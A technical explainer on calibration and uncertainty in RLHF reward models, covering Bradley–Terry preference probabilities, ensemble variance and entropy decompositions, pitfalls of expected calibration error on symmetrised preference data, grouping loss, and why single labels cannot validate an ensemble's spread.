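# Calibrated preference probabilities and calibrated ignorance in reward models

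## What are a preference probability and an ensemble's spread?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt by how much people would like it. Chatbot developers train one on human judgments and then use its scores to train the chatbot, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers train several reward models on the same task and call the set an ensemble. They use the average of the models' outputs as the prediction, and the spread of those outputs to estimate how much the training data left undetermined. For any pair of responses, an ensemble therefore gives both a predicted probability that a person prefers the first response and a measure of how much the models' predictions differ.

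### From pairwise labels to a probability

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and marks the better one. This format is common because comparing responses is often easier and more reliable than scoring them. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Annotators don't provide this number, so it has to be inferred from their choices during training.

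The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, links the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin, σ is the logistic function, and p is the preference probability. Equal rewards give p = 0.5, and a large positive margin gives p near 1. If the model assigns 1.8 to A and 0.7 to B, the margin is 1.1 and p is about 0.75.

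Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the annotator chose A and 1.39 if the annotator chose B. A label for A pushes the margin up with a strength equal to the size of the loss's slope, 1 − p = 0.25, and a label for B pushes it down with strength p = 0.75. The pushes cancel when labels for A outnumber labels for B three to one, so among comparisons that the model cannot tell apart, training drives p towards the fraction of labels that favour A. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences".

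The target of the prediction is the true preference probability p*, which is the fraction of labels from the relevant population of annotators that would favour A. This fraction is rarely 0 or 1, because reasonable annotators may disagree.

The formula assumes that one score per response can explain every choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss. An early application to deep learning, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), had to modify the formula. In that study, people compared short film clips of an agent's behaviour. The plain formula sends p to 1 as the margin grows, but human raters make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is clearly better, so the researchers built a fixed chance of error into the prediction.

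### How an ensemble is made

Many settings of a model's parameters fit a finite training set about equally well but give different answers on new inputs. An ensemble samples a few of those settings. Members with the same starting weights and the same data would come out nearly identical, so their training has to differ in some way.

One way to make an ensemble's members differ is to vary their training data. In the 2017 film-clip experiments, each member trained on a sample as large as the original dataset but drawn from it with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, adapted the method to large language models. They copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuned each copy in full. For each member, they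 also set every comparison's weight to 2 or 0 by coin flip, so each trained on about half the data. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, used three models with different random seeds, initial output-layer weights and batches of training data.

Fine-tuning a whole language model several times takes a lot of compute, so some ensembles share most of the weights between members. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, tests two such designs. In one, a single frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, and several small neural networks, called heads, each map that vector to a reward. An extra loss term keeps each head close to its own random starting point so that the heads don't become alike. In the other, each member has its own output layer and its own LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that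 modifies the layers of a large model while the original weights stay fixed. Ensembles of neural networks tend to have five to ten members because of the compute they need; the benchmark in *probly* (2026), which covers uncertainty methods in general, uses ten.

*RewardUQ* takes the mean of the ensemble members' rewards for a response as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. But "spread" can refer to rewards, margins or probabilities, and the uncertainty estimate depends on which is used.

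Two ensemble members can agree about a comparison even when their rewards differ widely. Suppose the first gives A and B rewards of 1.8 and 0.7, and the second gives them 6.8 and 5.7. Both margins are 1.1 and both preference probabilities are 0.75, yet the standard deviation of the rewards is about 3.5 for each response. The cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between rewards, so it doesn't stop one member's rewards from drifting away from another's by a constant. *RewardUQ* counters this with a penalty that centres the rewards on zero, and describes the step as crucial and often neglected.

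Margins are free of the drift, but the logistic function compresses differences between large margins more than differences between small ones. Margins of −1 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, while margins of 4 and 6, which are just as far apart, correspond to 0.982 and 0.998. Gleave and Irving measured the variance of the members' preference probabilities, and the worked figures below use the same measure.

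### Two comparisons that both receive 0.5

Suppose a prompt asks for a short poem about autumn, and response A rhymes but response B does not. Annotators split evenly on this pair, as they did on thousands of similar pairs in the training set. The model outputs a preference probability of 0.5.

A question might instead be about an obscure programming language. Only one of the two answers works, and 97 of 100 qualified annotators would pick it. The training set contains nothing on this language, and the model again outputs 0.5.

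For the poems, p* is 0.5, so the prediction of 0.5 is exactly right. For the programming question, p* is either 0.97 or 0.03, depending on which response is called A, and a prediction of 0.5 gives no information about which response people prefer. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a drawing that people might see as a rabbit or a duck. If a conventional network gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the output doesn't show whether people are divided or the network lacks data.

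The uncertainty about the poems is aleatoric, or label noise, which is the variation in the labels that remains even when p* is known exactly. The uncertainty about the programming question is mostly epistemic, or ignorance. This is uncertainty about p* or the reward itself, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

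A single new label would affect the two states of belief differently. If the model's 0.5 reflects a known even split, one annotator's vote for A leaves the prediction for the next annotator at 0.5. If it instead reflects equal probabilities of p* = 0.97 and p* = 0.03, the same vote should move that prediction to about 0.94.

Which uncertainty is irreducible depends on the information the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when described by one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. For the poems, each annotator's taste could be such a feature, and a model with access to it might predict many of the votes that otherwise look like coin flips. The definitions here therefore fix both the model's input (a prompt and two responses) and the population of annotators.

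Researchers also differ on where they assume randomness arises. *RewardUQ* makes the more common assumption that the reward is a fixed function and that all the randomness enters when a person chooses, as one yes-or-no draw with probability p. Any spread in the rewards is then ignorance by definition. Lou and colleagues instead treat each reward as random. Each of their models outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the scores it gives a response. The standard deviation represents how much human preferences vary, and disagreement between models represents ignorance. Random rewards flatten the logistic curve, so a preference probability near 0.5 can come from noisy rewards as well as nearly equal ones.

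### Splitting the total into two parts

Under the common assumption, an ensemble's probabilities are enough to compute a figure for each kind of uncertainty. Let M members give probabilities p₁, …, p_M for the same comparison, with mean p̄. Code a label as 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise. A label that equals 1 with probability p̄ has variance p̄(1 − p̄), called the Bernoulli variance, and this total splits exactly:

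p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (p_m − p̄)² + average of p_m(1 − p_m).

The first term on the right is the variance of the members' probabilities, and researchers read it as epistemic uncertainty. The other is the average of the members' own Bernoulli variances, which they read as aleatoric. To check the identity, write the variance term as the average of p_m² minus p̄², and the Bernoulli term as p̄ minus the average of p_m². The averages of the squares cancel. (The variance here divides by M. The standard deviation in *RewardUQ* divides by one less than the number of members, so its square does not fit the identity exactly.)

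Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived a variance split of this kind along with a counterpart in terms of entropy. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, give the version for yes-or-no labels used here. The entropy of a probability p, in bits, is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The split is

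H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + I,

where I is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much the prediction would change, on average, if one learned which member was correct. It is large when the members disagree and vanishes when they agree, as *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) puts it. The average entropy takes the aleatoric role, and recent work on reward models relies on it: *AERO* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons to send out for labelling, uses the mean entropy of its ensemble's predictions as a proxy for the ambiguity of a pair.

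Here are both splits for an ensemble of four on the two comparisons above, with invented outputs that average 0.5 each time.

| | Poems | Programming question |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total variance | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Variance of the members' probabilities (epistemic) | 0.0002 | 0.1813 |
| Average Bernoulli variance (aleatoric) | 0.2498 | 0.0688 |
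| Total entropy, bits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mutual information, bits (epistemic) | 0.001 | 0.622 |
| Average entropy, bits (aleatoric) | 0.999 | 0.378 |

The two columns have the same total, but their parts are almost reversed. A single network could never produce the right-hand column, because the epistemic term is always zero for an ensemble with one member.

The variance and entropy versions usually rise and fall together, but not always. Two members at 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance, 0.0025, as two members at 0.85 and 0.95, but their mutual information is 0.007 bits, compared with 0.021 bits for the second pair. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, count this as a defect of the entropy version, because shifting every member's probability by the same amount should not change how ignorant the model is. Sale and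 colleagues show that the variance version avoids this defect.

### What the split describes

Wimmer and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, about what the aleatoric term means. If a model has no information about p* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its total variance is 0.25. The formula splits this into 1/12 (0.083) for ignorance and 1/6 (0.167) for label noise, so it attributes two thirds of the uncertainty to label noise even though the model has no information about p*. The algebra is correct, because the "aleatoric" term is an average over the values of p* that the model considers possible, and a model that spreads its belief widely will include many values that imply noisy labels. Wimmer and colleagues call the entropy version of this term the learner's current best guess of the true noise, and add that its relation to the true noise is "by no means clear".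 The term is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) uses decision theory to describe a model's predictive distribution as a set of subjective beliefs that depend on design choices and incomplete data. There is no general guarantee that these beliefs match the process that generates the labels. At best, the two entropy terms estimate how much uncertainty would remain and how much would disappear if the model received unlimited data, and those estimates can be far off. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reaches a compatible view by deriving both terms as components of the expected loss under the model's own beliefs.

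Suppose instead that all four members in the programming example output 0.50, because they started from the same pretrained model and none saw the obscure language in training. The variance of their probabilities is zero and the average Bernoulli variance is 0.25, so the decomposition classifies the comparison as pure label noise, even though 97 of 100 annotators agree. The identity still holds, as it would for any four numbers between 0 and 1.

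A preference probability of 0.75 is a prediction that three quarters of people's labels on comparisons like this one will favour A. Developers commonly check such predictions with the expected calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with label frequencies. The standard deviation across the ensemble members' probabilities, such as the 0.43 in the programming column of the table, is an estimate of how far the prediction may lie from p*. According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), developers use ensembles to penalise uncertain rewards during training and to choose which comparisons to have annotated. A prediction can be right about the labels while the spread around it is wrong, so the two need to be checked separately.

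## What does a low calibration error show?

A reward model has first-order calibration if, among the comparisons to which it gives probability p, a fraction p of the labels favour response A. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this on average. A model rarely outputs exactly the same probability twice, so evaluators sort its predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the predictions in each bin with the labels:

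ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |fₘ − aₘ|

Here n is the total number of predictions and nₘ is the number in bin m. aₘ is the average predicted probability in the bin, and fₘ is the fraction of the bin's labels that favour the response listed first. An ECE of 0.1 means that the predictions differ from the label frequencies by ten percentage points on average.

For an ensemble, this formula uses only the mean of the members' probabilities, not their spread. Two ensembles with the same mean predictions therefore have the same ECE, even if one ensemble's members agree closely and the other's disagree widely.

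### Entering each comparison in both orders

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. An evaluator who computes the ECE with the responses in this order will get a misleading number, because every label is 1.

Suppose a model judges ten comparisons. On five of them it favours one response with probability 0.9, and the annotators agree with it four times. On the other five it favours one response with probability 0.7, and the annotators agree three times. The model is somewhat overconfident. But if the chosen response is always listed first, the observed frequency in every bin is 1, and the formula gives 0.36, which is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the chosen responses. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that a model can reach zero on this measure only by giving probability 1 to every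 chosen response. A model that correctly predicted a 60–40 split among annotators would therefore score badly.

Their remedy is to enter each comparison twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. If the model gave the chosen response 0.9, one row has prediction 0.9 and label 1, and the other has prediction 0.1 and label 0. The ten comparisons become twenty rows:

| Predicted probability | Rows | Labels for the response listed first | Observed frequency | Gap |
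|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The ECE is now 0.10, and the table also shows that the model is overconfident, since every prediction is further from 0.5 than the observed frequency. *RewardUQ* uses the same symmetrised set for its calibration measures. On this set, a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability, is symmetric about the point (0.5, 0.5). Overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal, and underconfidence gives it an S shape.

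An older method bins predictions by the larger of the two probabilities, which it treats as the model's confidence, and counts how often the favoured response won. The overall ECE is the same, though the diagram covers only the range from 0.5 to 1. Some datasets still use a fixed order. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) always place the preferred item second, so every label is 1 and their reliability diagrams cover half of the probability range. A fixed order is harmless only if the evaluator uses the older method.

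### Zero error without any knowledge

Suppose a reward model gives every response the same reward. Every margin is then 0, so every preference probability is 0.5. On a symmetrised set, half of the labels are 1, because each comparison contributes one label of each kind. All the predictions fall into one bin, where the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero.

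A model that outputs 0.5 for every comparison has zero expected calibration error (ECE) on a symmetrised preference set, whatever the comparisons and labels, yet it chooses between responses no better than chance. Shen and colleagues note that a trivial predictor can always reach zero ECE by outputting the average label. In most prediction tasks it would have to learn that average from data, but on a symmetrised preference set the average is 0.5 by construction.

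Real models can move closer to this state and lower their ECE as they do. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public preference datasets after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons. They report the ECE for a seven-billion-parameter model, Llama2-7B-chat, trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses and rankings both come from language models. They tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark that designates one response in each pair as the better one. The ECE fell from 0.183 with no swaps to 0.086 with 30% of the training pairs swapped, even though the swaps added no information about what people prefer.

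The reason lies in what random flips do to label frequencies. If a fraction q of the original labels favours A on some type of comparison, flipping 30% of them leaves

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

Flipping the labels changes a fraction of 0.95 to 0.68 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The majority still prefers the same response, so a model trained on the flipped labels can still pick the right response while giving it a much less extreme probability. Shen and colleagues observed both effects. The model kept 93.6% of its peak accuracy on UltraFeedback's evaluation set, and its probabilities on RewardBench clustered around 0.5. The model trained on unflipped labels was probably overconfident on RewardBench, so moving the probabilities toward 0.5 brought them closer to the observed frequencies. If that model had been calibrated there, the same shift would have made it underconfident and raised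 the ECE.

The two ECE values come from one model and one dataset, but Shen and colleagues found the drift towards 0.5 across all their datasets and model sizes. Small models also tend to predict probabilities near 0.5 without added noise. *RewardUQ* trained models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. All had an ECE below 0.1, and the smaller model's predictions clustered more heavily around 0.5.

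### Calibration is a property of groups

A calibrated prediction matches the average of p* over all comparisons that receive it, but the individual values of p* can lie far from that average. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer-risk model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The model is calibrated for this group, but if everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, 0.6 is wrong for every patient.

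*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration using a grouping function, which sorts inputs into the classes that the model distinguishes. The prediction has to be right on average within each class, but the classes can be coarse. The constant model, which gives every comparison the same probability, puts all comparisons into one class, so it is calibrated if that probability is right on average across all of them.

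The error that comes from lumping together comparisons with different p* is the grouping loss. To see how it fits with the others, let y be the label (1 if the person prefers the response listed first, 0 otherwise), p the prediction, and c the average of p* over all comparisons that receive the prediction p. The expected squared error, known as the Brier score, splits into three parts:

average of (p − y)² = average of (p − c)² + average of (c − p*)² + average of p*(1 − p*).

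The expected squared error is the sum of the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible label noise. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive this identity as a special case of a rule for many loss functions, and we can check it in two steps. For a single comparison, the label y is 1 with probability p* and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of (p − y)² is (p − p*)² plus the variance of the label, p*(1 − p*). Among comparisons that share the same p, the average of (p − p*)² is the squared gap between p and the mean of p*, plus the variance of p*.

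The cross-entropy loss used in training can be divided in the same way. Its grouping loss is the information that the full comparison would still give about the label once p is known, and its label noise is the average entropy of p*.

The poems and the programming question show how different the parts can be. The value of p* was 0.5 for the poems and either 0.97 or 0.03 for the programming question, depending on the order of the responses. The table gives the split for three models.

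| Model and comparisons | Predictions | ECE | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Label noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model, poems | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Constant model, programming | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.029 | 0.250 |
| Underconfident model, programming | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.102 |
| Accurate model, programming | 0.97 or 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

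The ECE corresponds only to the calibration loss, but uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. In the programming rows, the underconfident model has the worst ECE, but its predictions are closer to p* (0.27 away) than those of the perfectly calibrated constant model (0.47 away).

High accuracy does not rule out grouping loss either. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a group of comparisons whose p* ranges from 0.55 to 0.85 with a mean of 0.7. The model always picks the response that most people prefer, so no other model could be more accurate, and its ECE is zero, but its probabilities are wrong for most of the comparisons. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct such a case. For similar reasons, *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that evaluators should report other components of the loss alongside the calibration error. The grouping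 loss is zero only if all comparisons with the same prediction have the same p*, which is unlikely when they include poems, code and medical advice.

### How the split bears on an ensemble's spread

For comparisons that share a prediction, the grouping loss and the label noise add up to c(1 − c), the variance of a label that favours the first response with probability c. This has the same form as the identity for ensembles, in which p̄(1 − p̄) equals the variance of the members' probabilities plus their average Bernoulli variance. The ensemble identity averages over the members' probabilities for one comparison, while this one averages over the actual p* of many comparisons.

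If an ensemble's mean is calibrated, the variance across its members' predictions should therefore estimate the grouping loss, and the members' average Bernoulli variance should estimate the label noise. A low ECE shows that the mean p̄ is close to c, so the two estimates add up to roughly the right total. It gives no evidence about how the ensemble divides that total between ignorance and noise.

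Recalibration has the same limit. In Platt scaling, an evaluator fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces the preference probability with σ(a × margin + b). *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' ordinary conversations with chatbots, fits these numbers on half of its test data and reports an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. If a is positive, this rescaling preserves the order of the margins, so the model distinguishes the same comparisons as before. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that any such adjustment of the output can reduce the calibration loss but does not change the grouping loss. To reduce the grouping loss, a developer has to give the model more information or a better representation of the responses.

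The Brier score includes the grouping loss but combines it with label noise. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a score of 0.15 could come from perfect probabilities on a noisy task or from poor ones on a task with almost no noise. But two models tested on the same comparisons face the same label noise, so any difference in their expected Brier scores is a difference in their average squared distance from p*.

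Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing uncertainty about a reward model on a simulated walking task. Their own method had the lowest ECE, which they take as a sign of the "quality of posterior approximation", meaning that its distribution over possible reward models is a good one. However, an ensemble that chose its own training comparisons had the lowest Brier score. This suggests, from three runs of one task, that the ensemble's predictions were closer to p* despite its higher ECE. Neither score measures the quality of the distributions themselves, since both use only the average prediction.

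Measuring the grouping loss directly is difficult because ordinary datasets do not include p*. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take inputs with similar scores, divide them into regions by their features, and compare the label frequencies of the regions. If inputs with a score of 0.7 fall into two equally sized regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. It could be higher because the method misses variation within each region. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, especially on data that differed from the training data.

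### What the calibration error is good for

The ECE remains the standard check partly because evaluators can compute it. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) observes that the calibration loss is simple to interpret and easy to estimate with enough data, whereas the other components depend on p*.

Calibration error is also good at detecting systematic over- and underconfidence, which can be large. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a distribution over quality ratings. On RewardBench, with the ratings merged into bad, normal and good, the untrained baseline had an ECE of 26.72% and an accuracy of 69.56%. Training reduced the ECE to 10.62% and raised accuracy to 81.04%. A further refinement brought them to 5.18% and 90.90%. Because accuracy improved along with calibration, these models did not reach a low ECE just by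 moving their predictions towards an uninformative average.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across many reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Models with lower ECE tended to score higher on the benchmark. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where a small slip can make a whole response wrong.

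Miscalibration can harm training when a developer uses the model's output as a reward. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model that scores the work of software agents without running the code. If the model is calibrated, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 succeed. If only 50% succeed, these attempts consistently get too much credit, which affects each update of the agent. The ECE estimates the average size of such errors.

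A developer can also use calibrated probabilities to predict label frequencies without knowing p* for each comparison. If 1,000 new comparisons resemble the test data and the reward model assigns each a probability of 0.75, about 750 labels will favour the first response.

Thies and colleagues suggest a more ambitious use, distinguishing questions on which people agree from those on which they are divided. First-order calibration is not enough for this, since the poems and the programming question can both receive 0.5 from a calibrated model. Predictions near 0 or 1 are more informative. If a calibrated model gives 0.98 to a group of comparisons, their average p* is 0.98, so people can be evenly divided on only a few of them.

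### Bins, sample size and the test distribution

The choice of bins affects the estimated calibration error because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If a model predicts 0.72 for comparisons with a label frequency of 0.60, and 0.78 for an equal number with a label frequency of 0.90, the average prediction and the observed frequency in a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 are both 0.75, so the bin shows no error. With unlimited data, the binned ECE can therefore never exceed the true ECE. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example in which the true ECE is 0.5 and the binned ECE is close to zero.

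Symmetrised preference data, which includes each comparison in both orders, can also make calibration error misleadingly low. With an odd number of bins, the middle bin contains both copies of every comparison that falls into it, so its average prediction and observed frequency are both exactly 0.5. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 0.52 to the response it favours and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is 0.38 with ten bins but zero with fifteen, because the middle bin then runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and contains all the predictions. This matters most for models whose predictions cluster around 0.5.

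Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer labels in each bin. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, a bin with 25 labels and a true frequency of 0.5 will show an average gap of about 0.08 by chance. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and reports that bins with equal numbers of predictions have a lower bias than bins of equal width. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample size. The paper cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size. With a proportionality constant of one, that gives about 14 bins for 3,000 comparisons. The reversed copies should not count towards the 3,000 because they contain no new labels.

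The number of bins can noticeably change the ECE. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of the confidence that language models state in their own answers. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins because the stated confidences were concentrated on a few values.

Calibration error depends on where the comparisons and labels came from, however large the sample is. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to two kinds of comparison, one with p* = 0.9 and one with p* = 0.5. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, the labels favour the first response 70% of the time and the model is calibrated. If the second kind later becomes three times as common as the first, the frequency falls to 0.6. Neither the model nor anyone's preferences have changed, but part of the grouping loss has become a calibration error of 0.1. A different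 population of annotators can have a similar effect by changing p* itself. Training a chatbot against the reward model also changes the mix, because the chatbot learns to produce responses that score highly, and these may be rare in the data used to measure the ECE.

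## Why can single labels not check the spread?

An ensemble with a calibrated mean gets the total of ignorance and label noise about right. To check how it divides that total, an evaluator must know how much p* varies among comparisons the model treats alike. Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, and that label is 1 or 0 whatever the value of p*. Very different amounts of ignorance can therefore fit such data equally well.

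### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose an evaluator compares a new chatbot with an old one. Every prompt appears once, one annotator judges each pair of responses, and the label is 1 if the annotator prefers the new chatbot's response.

In world A, p* is 0.7 for every comparison, so annotators always split 70–30 in favour of the new chatbot. In world B, annotators never disagree. Everyone prefers the new chatbot's response in 70% of the comparisons (p* = 1) and the old one's in the other 30% (p* = 0), but the reward model cannot distinguish these two kinds of comparison.

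In ensemble 1, all ten members give every comparison a probability of 0.7. In ensemble 2, seven members give a probability of 1 and three give 0. Both ensembles have a mean probability of 0.7, but the variance across members is 0 in ensemble 1 and 0.21 in ensemble 2.

In either world 70% of the labels are 1, so both ensembles have an ECE of zero. The log loss of the mean prediction is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611 in all four combinations. The expected squared error splits, as before, into label noise and the squared distance from p*. If Y is the label and p̄ the mean prediction, then for a single comparison

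E[(Y − p̄)²] = p*(1 − p*) + (p̄ − p*)².

This follows from writing Y − p̄ as (Y − p*) + (p* − p̄) and squaring it, because the cross term averages to zero.

In world A, the noise term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the error term is zero. In world B, the noise term is zero. The error term is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for 70% of the comparisons and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for the other 30%, which averages to 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. The total is therefore 0.21 in both worlds, but it is all noise in world A and all ignorance in world B.

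| World | Ensemble | ECE | Log loss | Squared error | Reported variance | Actual variance of p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Ensemble 1 has the right spread only in world A, and ensemble 2 only in world B.

A different metric would not help, because the labels have the same distribution in both worlds. Each label is 1 with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Any number an evaluator computes from the labels and the ensemble's outputs therefore also has the same distribution in both worlds, however many comparisons the test set contains.

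The two worlds are the extremes of a range. If p* were 0.9 for half of the comparisons and 0.5 for the rest, the noise would be 0.17 and the variance of p* would be 0.04, which again add up to 0.21. The labels are compatible with any variance from 0 to 0.21. We can't use that upper limit to detect a bad ensemble, because probabilities with a mean of 0.7 cannot have a variance above 0.21.

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast using pictures. Every picture may look equally like a vase and two faces, or the set may mix clear vases with clear faces that a classifier cannot tell apart.

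### Scores that use every member

The ECE, log loss and squared error in the table use only the ensemble's mean. An evaluator could score each member separately and average the results, so that the spread affects the score. By the same algebra as before, the average of the members' squared errors equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. Ensemble 1 then scores 0.21 and ensemble 2 scores 0.42. These scores are the same in both worlds, so ensemble 1 has the better score even in world B, where its spread is wrong.

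Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss function could reward a model for honestly reporting its uncertainty about p*. Suppose the model's belief about p* has mean p̄, and it incurs a loss L(Q, Y) when it reports a distribution Q and the label turns out to be Y. By the model's own lights, the expected loss is

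p̄ × L(Q, 1) + (1 − p̄) × L(Q, 0).

The belief enters this formula only through its mean. One model might believe p* is exactly 0.7, while another believes p* is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Every report has the same expected loss for both models, so the same reports are best for both, and no loss can make the honest report the only best one for each. A loss can give both honest reports the same score, as the squared error of the mean does, but then it doesn't check the spread. Bengs and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no loss that does for the spread what cross-entropy does for the mean.

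Some methods nevertheless train a network to output a distribution over p* from single labels. Their loss is typically the average loss under that distribution plus a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a uniform distribution. The average loss pushes the spread towards zero, for the same reason that ensemble 1 beat ensemble 2 above, and the penalty widens it. The developer's choice of λ therefore partly determines how ignorant the model appears. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) found that such losses encourage overconfidence or underconfidence, and that the estimated uncertainty does not fall as the sample grows.

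This distinction is easy to miss in work on reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) requires the variance of a reward to track true epistemic uncertainty, and recommends strictly proper scoring rules, particularly the Brier score, to achieve this. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability. But the Brier score is the squared error in the table, which is 0.21 in every row. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, so replacing it with the Brier score adds no information about the spread.

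The same paper also suggests soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. These could distinguish world A from world B, because a soft label equal to p* would be 0.7 throughout world A and either 0 or 1 in world B. But the paper proposes getting soft labels by asking an AI annotator how confident it is. That confidence is a prediction, and someone would have to check it against people's choices.

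Models that treat rewards as random have a related problem, because noisy rewards and nearly equal ones can produce the same preference probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model that learned both a mean and a variance from preference labels. It performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and its mean and variance remained strongly correlated. Adding coarse labels, called anchors, made it possible to separate the two.

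### Recalibrating the mean

Recalibration does not change the grouping loss or reveal its size. If both ensembles had started with a mean of 0.8, Platt scaling would lower the mean to 0.7 in both worlds, because the labels have the same distribution in both.

A recent method seems to be an exception, because it adjusts the spread itself using single labels. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, start from the observation that ordinary recalibration scales total uncertainty up or down everywhere. An ensemble may need more uncertainty where data are scarce and less where they are plentiful. Their method therefore fits two constants. For two possible labels, it replaces each member's margin with

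(mean margin + c₂ × (member's margin − mean margin)) / c₁.

The constant c₁ makes all the predictions more or less extreme, and c₂ moves the members' predictions further apart or closer together. The method uses the pair that minimises the log loss of the averaged prediction on a calibration set.

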